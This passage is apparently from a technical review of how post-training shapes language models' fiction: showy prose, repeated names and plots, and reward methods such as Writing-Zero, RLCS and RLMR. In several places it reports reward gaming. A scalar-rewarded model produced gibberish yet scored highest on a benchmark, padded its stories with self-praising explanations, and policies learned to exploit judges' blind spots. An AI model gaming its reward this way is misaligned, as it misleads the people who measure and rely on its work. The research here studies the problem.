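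Alexander compares this with an essay by a Kenyan writer whom people accuse of sounding like ChatGPT. The writer learned English composition for a school exam that could decide a child's future. Pupils memorized lists of "wow words", opened with a proverb, and never wrote that a character simply walked. Alexander argues that the pupils and their markers also had an imperfect command of English. The comparison shows that pressure to score well can lead people to write showy prose, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened with R1.

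That part is an inference from the models' output. DeepSeek has published an outline of R1's training but not the preference data, and OpenAI hasn't described how it trained the fiction model. Alexander's premise that R1 was small even for its time also looks wrong. R1 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token.

Other explanations fit the same stories. The scorers may have been language models rather than untrained readers. That would account for the showy phrases, since Christoph Heilig's tests found that OpenAI's models gave high marks to this sort of language. The models may have picked up the habit by imitating ambitious human prose or text by earlier models, which would help explain why different companies' models share it. The famous passages may also be showier than R1's usual work, because people share what strikes them. *AI Can't Write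 Good Fiction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that every piece of R1's creative writing that went viral was about AI itself. The essay judged the stories by models of early 2025 passable at best, without the sharpness of the better stories in an online magazine of very short fiction.

DeepSeek has released both R1 and the base model from which it trained R1, so anyone with enough computing power could test part of this. A researcher could have both models continue the same hundred story openings and count the eyeball kicks per thousand words. If the base model used nearly as many as R1, ratings could hardly be the main cause. If R1 used far more, something in post-training would be responsible, but the researcher would still have to find out whether it was the ratings, the example answers that R1 imitated, or its training on mathematics and code.

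## Why trained models tell similar stories

Some habits do harm only when they recur across many stories, unlike a flashy phrase, which can spoil a single one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold, and a man called Liam wonders why.

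A reward is usually calculated from a single story, so it doesn't measure how similar that story is to the model's others. GRPO compares each story's score with the average for its group. If a group contains four copies of the same story and each scores 8, every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing to discourage the repetition. A thousand copies also have the same average reward as a thousand different stories that score 8 each.

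Training can also make a varied policy's stories more alike. With no KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward writes only the kind of story that scores best, however small its lead. Suppose comic stories score 6.0 and sad ones 5.9, and the model starts out writing both equally often. Even with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy writes comic stories 92% of the time.

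### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that stories would become more alike even if the competing kinds were equally good. They propose that people who compare texts slightly favor the more familiar one, and they call this "typicality bias". Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to rate easily processed text more highly. As a measure of familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use p_ref, the probability that the base model (the model before post-training) gives to a text. The reward then has two parts:

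reward = quality + α log p_ref

The coefficient α is the size of the bonus for familiarity. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each text's old probability by exp(reward / β). Since exp((α/β) log p_ref) is the same as p_ref^(α/β), the new probability is proportional to

p_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

Suppose the base model opens 60% of its stories with a funeral and 40% with a wedding, and raters like both openings equally. Without the bonus, training doesn't change these shares. If α/β = 4, the exponent is 5. Raising the shares to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, 88% of the stories open with a funeral and 12% with a wedding. If α/β = 9, 98% open with a funeral.

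Zhang and colleagues estimated the bonus from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that the bonus exists in that dataset, but it is of little use for estimating how strong the bonus is for stories. HelpSteer covers general requests to an assistant, where the more predictable of two correct answers may be clearer. Zhang and colleagues also measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so a trainer can't put 0.57 directly into the formula for a story of several hundred tokens. A taste for the familiar also isn't always a bias, since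 some of the people who asked a chatbot for the same scene thousands of times may have wanted something familiar.

### Lighthouse keepers

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of the request "Write a story" to four smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

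Models tend to give a default answer to a request with no details, although Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts. Counting words can miss plots that are repeated in different words. *Echoes in AI* (2025) discusses GPT-4's continuations of a Kafka story. They count as new by their wording but are conventional and very similar to one another, while Kafka's own ending is unusual.

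*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) provides the best comparison of whole plots by models and human writers. It uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, with human stories of 200 to 300 words, and stories that ten models wrote for the same prompts. A judge, usually an automated one, picked which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. On 100 test cases, the automated judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

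Each comparison tested which of two candidate stories more closely resembled a reference story. For most of the larger models, a candidate by the same model as the reference was the closer match 80% to 90% of the time. When humans wrote both the reference and one candidate, the human candidate was the closer match only 30.8% of the time, so a model's story usually resembled the human reference more than another human's story did.

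If models wrote bland stories near the middle of the human range, those stories would be closer to most human stories than human stories are to each other. This is because, when stories are scattered independently around an average, the mean squared distance between two of them is twice the mean squared distance from one of them to the average. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise describe the leading models as converging on a "mean" narrative.

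### How similar is too similar?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of requests by having 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

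Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but Jiang and colleagues call this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer may compare time to a river and another may compare it to a thief, but both are short metaphors about time in a chatbot's style. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the share. The excess is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

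Of 750 answers about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% still used a river metaphor. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. The story comparison by Thennal D K and Hatzel is stronger evidence for fiction because its human stories answer the same prompts as the models' stories.

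### Which stage of training is responsible

Typicality bias works through preference data, so its effect should appear once preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

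Preference training halved the remaining variety, which fits the theory that bias in preference data makes a model's stories more alike. But about 70% of the total loss of variety came before preference training, so that bias can't explain it. Training a model to imitate example answers can also reduce variety, especially if the examples are similar, and so can the fixed format that chat models use for every message.

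*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at similar stages of training by having it continue *New Yorker* stories. The study measured how unevenly each text moved between topics, since human writers often stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump. The base model's movement was 8% less uneven than the human writers'. The gap grew to 15% after instruction fine-tuning and 22% by the end of post-training, so more than a third of the final gap was present before post-training. The base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format, so some of the rise from 8% to 15% may come from the change of prompt.

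This measures variation within a story. Li and colleagues also compared style across stories and found that the model's style was nearly the same whether it was continuing *New Yorker* fiction, workshop stories or stories from a free website. The differences in style between these sources were over 90% smaller in the model's versions than in the human ones.

Post-training doesn't always make a model's outputs too similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

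The lighthouse keepers are harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text but appeared in 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or about 4%. Hamilton and Mimno found stories that could have taught the model these words, but they say that the words' frequency doesn't explain why they dominate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates this work when it describes it as tracing the pattern from end to end.

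The typicality formula shows how a kind of story with a small share could come to dominate if it starts out more common than each other kind. Suppose lighthouse stories make up 4% of what a model writes, another 96 kinds make up 1% each, and all are equally good. With an exponent of 5, lighthouse stories get 4⁵ = 1,024 times the weight of any other kind and end up at 91% of the total.

In OLMo's data, however, lighthouse stories had no such lead, and fan fiction was far more common. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would remove many of the alternatives and leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They haven't tested this. The words also became more common at each stage, from 3.0% of stories in the instruction data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement data, so the choice was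 already somewhat narrower in the later datasets.

### Better stories, less variety

Human writing can also become more alike when people take ideas from a model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

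In Doshi and Hauser's study, giving writers access to five ideas from a model raised ratings of their stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. This is a modest shift, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using the model but readers as a whole get less variety.

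How people use a model affects how similar their stories are. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories by different people became more similar in genre when the AI did most of the creative work, but there was no significant increase when people still helped find ideas and outline. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed groups over repeated rounds of storytelling. AI-only groups started with the most diverse stories but became less diverse, while mixed groups of people and AI became more diverse and ended with more diverse stories than the AI-only groups.

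### Asking for variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for five stories in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability. They reason that if a model gives the most typical response to a request, asking for a joke produces the most typical joke, but asking for a range of jokes produces a varied range. From the opening "Without a goodbye", the method produced one story about a friend's curt email about moving to Patagonia, another about the last star in the universe going out, and a third about a DJ collapsing in the middle of a dance.

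The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. Human raters noticed a smaller change in stories, whose average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01. In the Tulu test, the method kept the diversity of poems at around 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for a direct request. So post-training had hidden much of the variety without removing it. The simplest version of the method lowered quality with smaller models.

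Other prompt wordings have given mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. All five raised diversity as measured by embeddings. With the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly, so part of the gain may have been only in how the answers were worded.

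Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories that models had written so far for the same prompt and asked it for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they still resembled other models' stories far more than human ones. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who compared a model's outputs only with one another, because those outputs can become more varied without becoming more like human writing. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, helped only the version of OLMo that hadn't yet undergone preference training.

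Variety can also come from the prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 plots with ten different AI personas. Its findings suggest that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI with the same prompt.

### Training for variety

Varied stories can satisfy fewer readers than similar ones. If 70% of readers want a comic story and 30% a sad one, a model that always writes comedy satisfies 70% of them, while a model that picks at random in the same proportions satisfies only 58%. Variety helps when the model knows what each reader wants, or when a reader comes back wanting a different story.

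The most direct fix is to reward a set of stories together. With the comic stories that score 6.0 and the sad ones that score 5.9, the original reward favored 100% comic. If the trainer adds 0.1 times the probability that two randomly chosen stories are of different kinds, the best mixture becomes 75% comic and 25% sad. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) uses a related method, training on comparisons between groups of answers. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned to write high-quality fiction in varied genres, comparing groups of stories worked better than comparing single stories.

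Another approach keeps ordinary preference pairs but gives some of them more weight. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) weights training examples by how far an answer differs from the others for the same prompt. As a simplified example, suppose four stories for the bad-week reader each won a comparison. Three are about a village bakery and one is the heist. Any two bakery stories are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.7 from the heist. The average distance to the other three is 0.3 for a bakery story and 0.7 for the heist, so the heist gets 44% of the total weight instead of 25%. The weight applies only to answers that people preferred, so a strange story that lost its comparison gains nothing.

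*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers build training data, describes two related methods. One selects preference pairs in a way that preserves good but rare answers. The other, creative preference optimization, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Using a simulated reader to measure surprise would bring back the problem that such a reader never learns.

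All of these methods need a model that already produces some good, unusual stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore continues the base model's pretraining on varied creative writing before any reinforcement.

### Searching without a goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the reward. Their method, novelty search, scores each attempt by its average distance from the k most similar attempts so far:

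novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

In an experiment with simulated robots in a maze, rewarding the robots for getting close to the exit tended to trap them in dead ends beside it, because the route to the exit first led away from it. Robots rewarded for ending up somewhere new solved the maze far more reliably, although the reward did not depend on the exit.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that ambitious goals are often easier to reach by not pursuing them directly, because the steps on the way don't resemble the goal. Nobody developed vacuum tubes to build computers. In fiction, a policy might tell the story of the late father's workshop as an inventory of his tools. Its first attempts would probably be worse than a conventional version, so training on quality would make them rarer before the policy had learned to do it well, while novelty search would keep them.

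But Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they ended up, and a maze has only so many places. Once the robots have tried the dead ends, the remaining new places lie further along the route. In contrast, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 words, nearly all of them meaningless, so a search for new text could produce new nonsense forever. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity gives random, unhelpful responses.

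A trainer could shrink the space of possible stories by comparing them on a few features, such as the setting, the narrator and the kind of ending. A search for novel stories would then run out of new combinations, but it could fill every combination with a bad story. The search also needs a quality filter, such as a rule that rewards novelty only in stories above a minimum score.

The filter brings back part of the goal that Lehman and Stanley wanted to drop, along with the judge's mistakes. Novelty search might find these mistakes sooner, because it pushes the policy towards kinds of text the judge has rarely seen. If the judge scores impressive nonsense highly, each new variety of nonsense passes the filter and earns the full novelty reward.

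The argument for novelty search supports keeping unusual but competent stories in training for longer than their scores justify. Trainers still have to judge quality, though. Lehman and Stanley could check whether a robot had reached the exit of a maze, but a trainer needs readers to recognise a good story.

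## Reinforcement methods tried on creative writing

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train models on stories or other creative writing. Each team needed a scorer to supply the reward and a judge to assess whether the trained model had improved. If the judge shares the scorer's blind spots, it will report progress even when the model has only learned to exploit them. The reliability of a result therefore depends partly on how different the scorer and the judge were.

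### Matching a story to a critique

*Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an early attempt by Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, took its reward from CARP, a model trained on passages of fiction paired with human-written critiques. CARP converts a passage and a critique into lists of numbers and compares them, giving a high score when the critique fits the passage. A trainer who wants sadder stories can write a critique saying that a story is sad and reward the storytelling model for stories that match it.

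Plain fine-tuning on this score didn't reliably produce stories that met the stated preference. This may be because a one-sentence critique describes what someone wants only loosely, and its wording has accidental associations that a policy can exploit. The team tuned CARP further, replacing the hand-written wording with a learned one. Human participants then preferred the resulting stories to those of a language model 20 times as large. All the models were weak by today's standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

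### Comparing a story with its siblings

Later methods often compare stories instead of scoring them one at a time. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba trained a generative reward model that reads two texts written for the same request. The model writes criteria suited to that request, critiques both texts, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 texts takes 120 comparisons. Their method needs only 15, because it picks one text at random from the group and compares the others with it. A text gets a reward of +1 if it beats this reference and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the policy writes four stories and the judge would rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. With B as the reference, A gets +1 while C and D get −1. With C as the reference, A and B get +1 and D gets −1. Averaged over every possible reference, a story's reward is twice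 its win rate minus one, so the reward from a single reference is a rough estimate of how often the story wins. The reference also gets better as the policy does, which raises the standard a story has to beat.

If the reference is so good or so bad that nearly every comparison goes the same way, the method discards the group. In a group of 16, that happens when at least 13 rewards are the same.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and an ordinary scalar reward model.

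| | Before training | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-explanation | | 417 | 58 |
| WritingBench | 6.89 | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| In-house evaluator | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |

A self-explanation is text about how well the response meets the user's request. For example, a story for someone who has had a bad week might be followed by a paragraph about how its gentle tone addresses her stress. Such text made up 22% of the average response in the scalar run and 4% in the pairwise run. It accounts for well over half of the difference in length between the two runs, so the scalar run's stories were much less bloated than the total lengths suggest.

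Worse, the scalar run's responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish, yet the model had the highest WritingBench score of all those Jia and colleagues tested.

The in-house evaluator, which was not misled, is a reward model trained on human preferences for responses to the same 211 test requests. Its scores correlated strongly with human judgments. That makes it a good guide to what the company's annotators like, but not an independent check on their taste. The requests also covered a wide range of everyday writing, so the scores don't measure fiction specifically.

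The pairwise reward model produced the better policy even though it was less accurate than the scalar model. On held-out pairs of cultural and creative texts, the pairwise model agreed with people 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. This doesn't establish that pairwise comparison led to the better policy, because the two runs differed in several ways. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 pairs of all kinds, and the pairwise model from about 10,000 pairs of writing. The scalar run also used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, while the pairwise run didn't.

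Human judges compared a different pair of models, both trained from a version that could already follow instructions. On 166 requests, they preferred the pairwise-trained model 47 times and its starting point 13 times, with 106 ties, which is convincing evidence that reinforcement helped. Between the two trained models, they preferred the pairwise-trained one 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, with 120 ties. If those two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen nearly one time in five, so the results leave open whether the pairwise reward was better.

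### When one comparison in three is wrong

Another Alibaba team, Li and colleagues, used the same random-reference reward for stories. Their method, RLCS, relies on the screenwriters' preferences described earlier. The policy receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, and writes the next part of the story. A 32-billion-parameter generative reward model compares the policy's attempts.

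The screenwriters didn't explain their choices, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write explanations. They kept a pair for the first stage of training only if Gemini picked the screenwriters' choice whichever story came first. About 1,400 of the roughly 4,000 pairs passed. Random guessing would pass a quarter of them, so a pass rate of about a third suggests that Gemini and the screenwriters often disagreed. The remaining pairs went into a second stage, together with new pairs on which several language models all agreed. An appendix describes the preference data as machine-annotated but also mentions human judgments, so it is unclear how much the screenwriters' judgments shaped the reward model.

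The finished reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, so it was wrong on roughly one in three. The effect on training depends on whether these errors are random.

If they are, then out of 1,000 comparisons, 683 push the policy towards the better story and 317 push it towards the worse one. The net push is 366 in the right direction, a little over a third of what a perfect judge would give, so the policy improves, but slowly. The trainer could also take the majority of repeated judgments. With 19 independent judgments per pair, the majority would be right about 96% of the time.

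When Jia and colleagues took the majority of eight judgments, their reward model's accuracy on creative texts rose only from 57.5% to 59.2%. If the judgments had been independent, more of their errors would have cancelled out, and accuracy would have risen to about 66%. Many of the errors must have recurred from one judgment to the next, either because the model had a stable bias or because the human label reflected an unusual preference.

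Stable biases are much more dangerous in training than random errors. If most of the 317 errors favour the same habit, such as ending on a line of gentle wisdom, more comparisons only reinforce it. The 68.3% figure could reflect either kind of error. A trainer can look for a bias by having someone read the stories that wrongly won.

Accuracy during training is probably lower than 68.3%, because the team designed the test pairs to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and coherence.

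The story model had 72 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it was given further pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and trained to imitate excerpts from published novels. People then compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| RLCS compared with | RLCS preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
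| The same model trained with a scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These are some of the best results for reinforcement on stories, because people judged them and the first comparison isolates what reinforcement added. An imperfect reward still improved a capable model. If the judges came from the same circle as the screenwriters, shared taste may explain part of the advantage, but the aim was to match the taste of professionals. The comparison with Gemini is less informative because RLCS, unlike Gemini, was trained specifically for this task.

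The second row is weak evidence about scalar rewards in general. The scalar reward model agreed with screenwriters on 54.1% of the test pairs, so in every 100 pairs it agreed with them only about 8 more times than it disagreed. A scalar model trained on Reddit stories, with ten times as many pairs, did far better on its own test, so the weakness may come from the small amount of data.

Li and colleagues also weight each of the reward model's training judgments by whether it was correct and how confident the model was. Confident mistakes and correct judgments made with low confidence count 1.5 times the usual amount, and confident correct judgments count half the usual amount. This is meant to focus training on what the model hasn't yet learned. In a human comparison, the full method beat a version with equal weights 58.9% of the time.

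### Adding checks with a definite answer

A reward based only on quality ignores checkable requirements such as a word limit, and averaging quality with the result of the check doesn't always fix this. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ensures that a text that breaks a requirement never gets a positive advantage.

Suppose the reader with the bad week asks for a story of at most 1,000 words. The policy writes four stories, and only story B is within the limit.

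| Story | Words | Quality | Simple average | RLMR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 9 | 0.45 | −9 |
| B | 900 | 6 | 0.80 | 6 |
| C | 1,300 | 4 | 0.20 | −14 |
| D | 1,200 | 3 | 0.15 | −15 |
| Mean | | 5.5 | 0.40 | −8 |

The simple average rescales quality to between 0 and 1, then averages it with the check's score, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Because most of the group failed the check and lowered the group's mean, Story A scores above that mean. GRPO would therefore make stories like it more likely, even though it is 400 words too long.

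RLMR subtracts a penalty from every story that fails, and calculates the penalty afresh for each group:

penalty = (n × v + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of stories, k is the number that fail, v is the highest quality score among the failing stories, and S is the sum of all quality scores. The constant γ sets how far below the new mean the best failing story must score. With γ = 1, the penalty in the example is (36 + 4 − 22) / 1 = 18. Story A drops to −9, which is 1 below the new mean of −8. If every story fails, n − k is zero and no penalty can work, so the method discards the group.

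The guarantee covers only the sign of the advantage. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, A's advantage is −0.12 and B's is 1.67, so training barely discourages A but strongly encourages B.

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, took the quality score from a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices and used a Qwen model to check the requirements. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on quality alone earned the highest quality rewards of any run, but its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, also fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. RLMR, which combines the quality score with the checks, raised accuracy to 86.7%. Training on the checks alone made the writing worse.

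Software scores IFEval, so a judge's taste can't distort that result, but the second reward specifically trained instruction following. Claude models judged writing quality, while the rewards came from Tencent's and Alibaba's models, so the judging was somewhat independent of the training. On a set of 890 Chinese writing requests, the judge rated RLMR's response above a reference text 11.6% of the time, up from 3.9% before training. The reference was hard to beat because experts had picked the best of six leading models' answers for each request.

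People also compared the methods on 200 requests. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons against training on quality alone and 33.5% against the simple average. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which is what the 45.5% becomes if every comparison RLMR didn't win counts as half a win. Counting that way would be fair only if RLMR never lost.

RLMR's all-or-nothing check seems too strict for stories. Liao and colleagues argue that meeting some requirements is as bad as meeting none. That makes sense for an advertising slogan limited to 15 words, but few readers would mind if a bedtime story ran to 1,010 words instead of 1,000. RLMR is most useful for requirements that the reader treats as absolute, such as a request that the dog in the story survive.

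### Using a model's own judgment

All these methods need human preferences or a stronger model at some point. Motwani and colleagues tried to avoid both by relying on their finding, described earlier, that a small model can pick out a better story than it typically writes. They call this the generation-verification gap. It was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one, regardless of how many stories there were to choose from.

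When a judge chooses between two stories by the same policy, the expected improvement in quality is

gap = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

The accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two attempts differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge's weighted accuracy is 70%. Keeping the attempt the judge picks then raises average quality by (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a small enough training step improves the policy in proportion to this increase.

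The formula shows how self-improvement can stop. If the policy starts writing nearly the same story every time, the first factor shrinks to zero. If the stories still differ but the judge can no longer identify the better one, the second factor shrinks to zero. If the policy has found a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, the judge's accuracy falls below 0.5 and further training makes the stories worse.

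### One criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to keep both factors positive. In the main experiment, the policy is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the judge is a frozen copy of it. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. The judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

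Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the trainer adds another, up to 13. Plot comes second, characters third, and originality last. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the others share the other half equally.

Suppose the judge ranks three stories, the heist, the bakery story and the workshop novella, on three criteria. The best story on each criterion gets 1 because it beats both others, the middle one gets 0.5, and the last gets 0.

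| Story | Fits the prompt | Plot | Characters | Reward, steps 0–99 | Reward, steps 100–199 | Reward, steps 200–299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Bakery | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Workshop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the weights are a quarter for the prompt, a quarter for the plot and half for the characters, so the heist's reward is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The bakery story goes from the highest reward to the lowest, while the workshop novella, which training discouraged for 200 steps, becomes average. With equal weights, the novella's reward would have been 0.33, and training would still have discouraged it. The extra weight matters more later, because without it the thirteenth criterion would count for only a thirteenth of the reward.

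The timing comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The method is meant to switch criteria just before this small-scale over-optimization lowers quality.

The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the stories are, so it can't show progress, real or false, and the trainer has to measure quality separately. Comparing stories also doesn't remove the judge's biases, so a judge that favors flashy phrases will still rank the flashiest of the eight stories first.

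The method isn't cheap. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so a group needs 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are in use.

### What the curriculum added

In the main baseline, the judge used a fixed rubric to give each story an absolute score. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original did not consistently improve. Some of its stories also contained stray symbols or bits of other languages.

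Motwani and colleagues measured most of the win rates on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares two models' stories. The curriculum method beat the original model 73.9% of the time and the fixed rubric 57.5%. One evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so either figure could easily be off by ten points. But over five training runs with different random seeds, the curriculum method reached an average of about 75%, while the fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%.

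The two methods differ in their comparisons and their curriculum, and further runs separated the effects of these differences. GPT-5.2 was the judge for every column of this table. Elo is a rating calculated from comparisons, with the original model set at 1,000.

| Training reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | Creative Writing v3 Elo | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
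| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1210 | 80.3 |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1357 | 79.6 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1195 | 82.0 |
| Curriculum, comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1577 | 80.9 |

Most of the gain in win rate came from replacing absolute scores with comparisons. Adding the curriculum to the comparisons raised the two win rates by 4.3 and 1.1 points and the Elo rating by a lot, but slightly lowered the LechMazur score. The curriculum's effect on quality is therefore less certain than the headline comparison suggests. The pattern reversed when the same team trained a model to answer health questions, where the curriculum with absolute scores did nearly as well as the full method. The team suggests that absolute scores work well for questions such as whether an answer lists the side effects, but not for whether a plot is clear.

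The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much. Motwani and colleagues chose an order they considered sensible for teaching, but three random orders produced win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench. Adding a KL penalty, which is commonly used to limit how far training changes a model, lowered the win rate to 50.5%, so at the strength they used, it stopped the improvement altogether.

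The curriculum has a clearer effect on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. The full method left the model with 93% of its original entropy at the end of training, while the fixed rubric with absolute scores left it with 73%. With comparisons but no curriculum, entropy had already fallen to 83% within 300 steps. The curriculum also reduced repeated phrases to below the original model's level, while the fixed rubric increased them. This probably helps keep the first factor of the gap from shrinking. But both measures describe word choice, and a model can be quite uncertain about its next word while still reusing the same plot.

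GPT-5.2 is a different model from the one that supplied the rewards, so the improvement doesn't only reflect the small reward model's preferences. But the evaluation is only partly independent, because FictionBench's judging criteria include originality, coherence, plot and following the prompt, all of which were also used in training. GPT-5.2 also belongs to the family of models that gave Christoph Heilig's nonsense high marks. On Creative Writing v3, the trained model's win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, but 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored the stories one at a time against a rubric, the trained model got 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

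### What the human readers compared

Three professionals with some involvement in creative writing, all native English speakers, also read the stories. Each compared the same 500 pairs, one story by the original model and one by the trained model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The readers didn't systematically favour longer stories.

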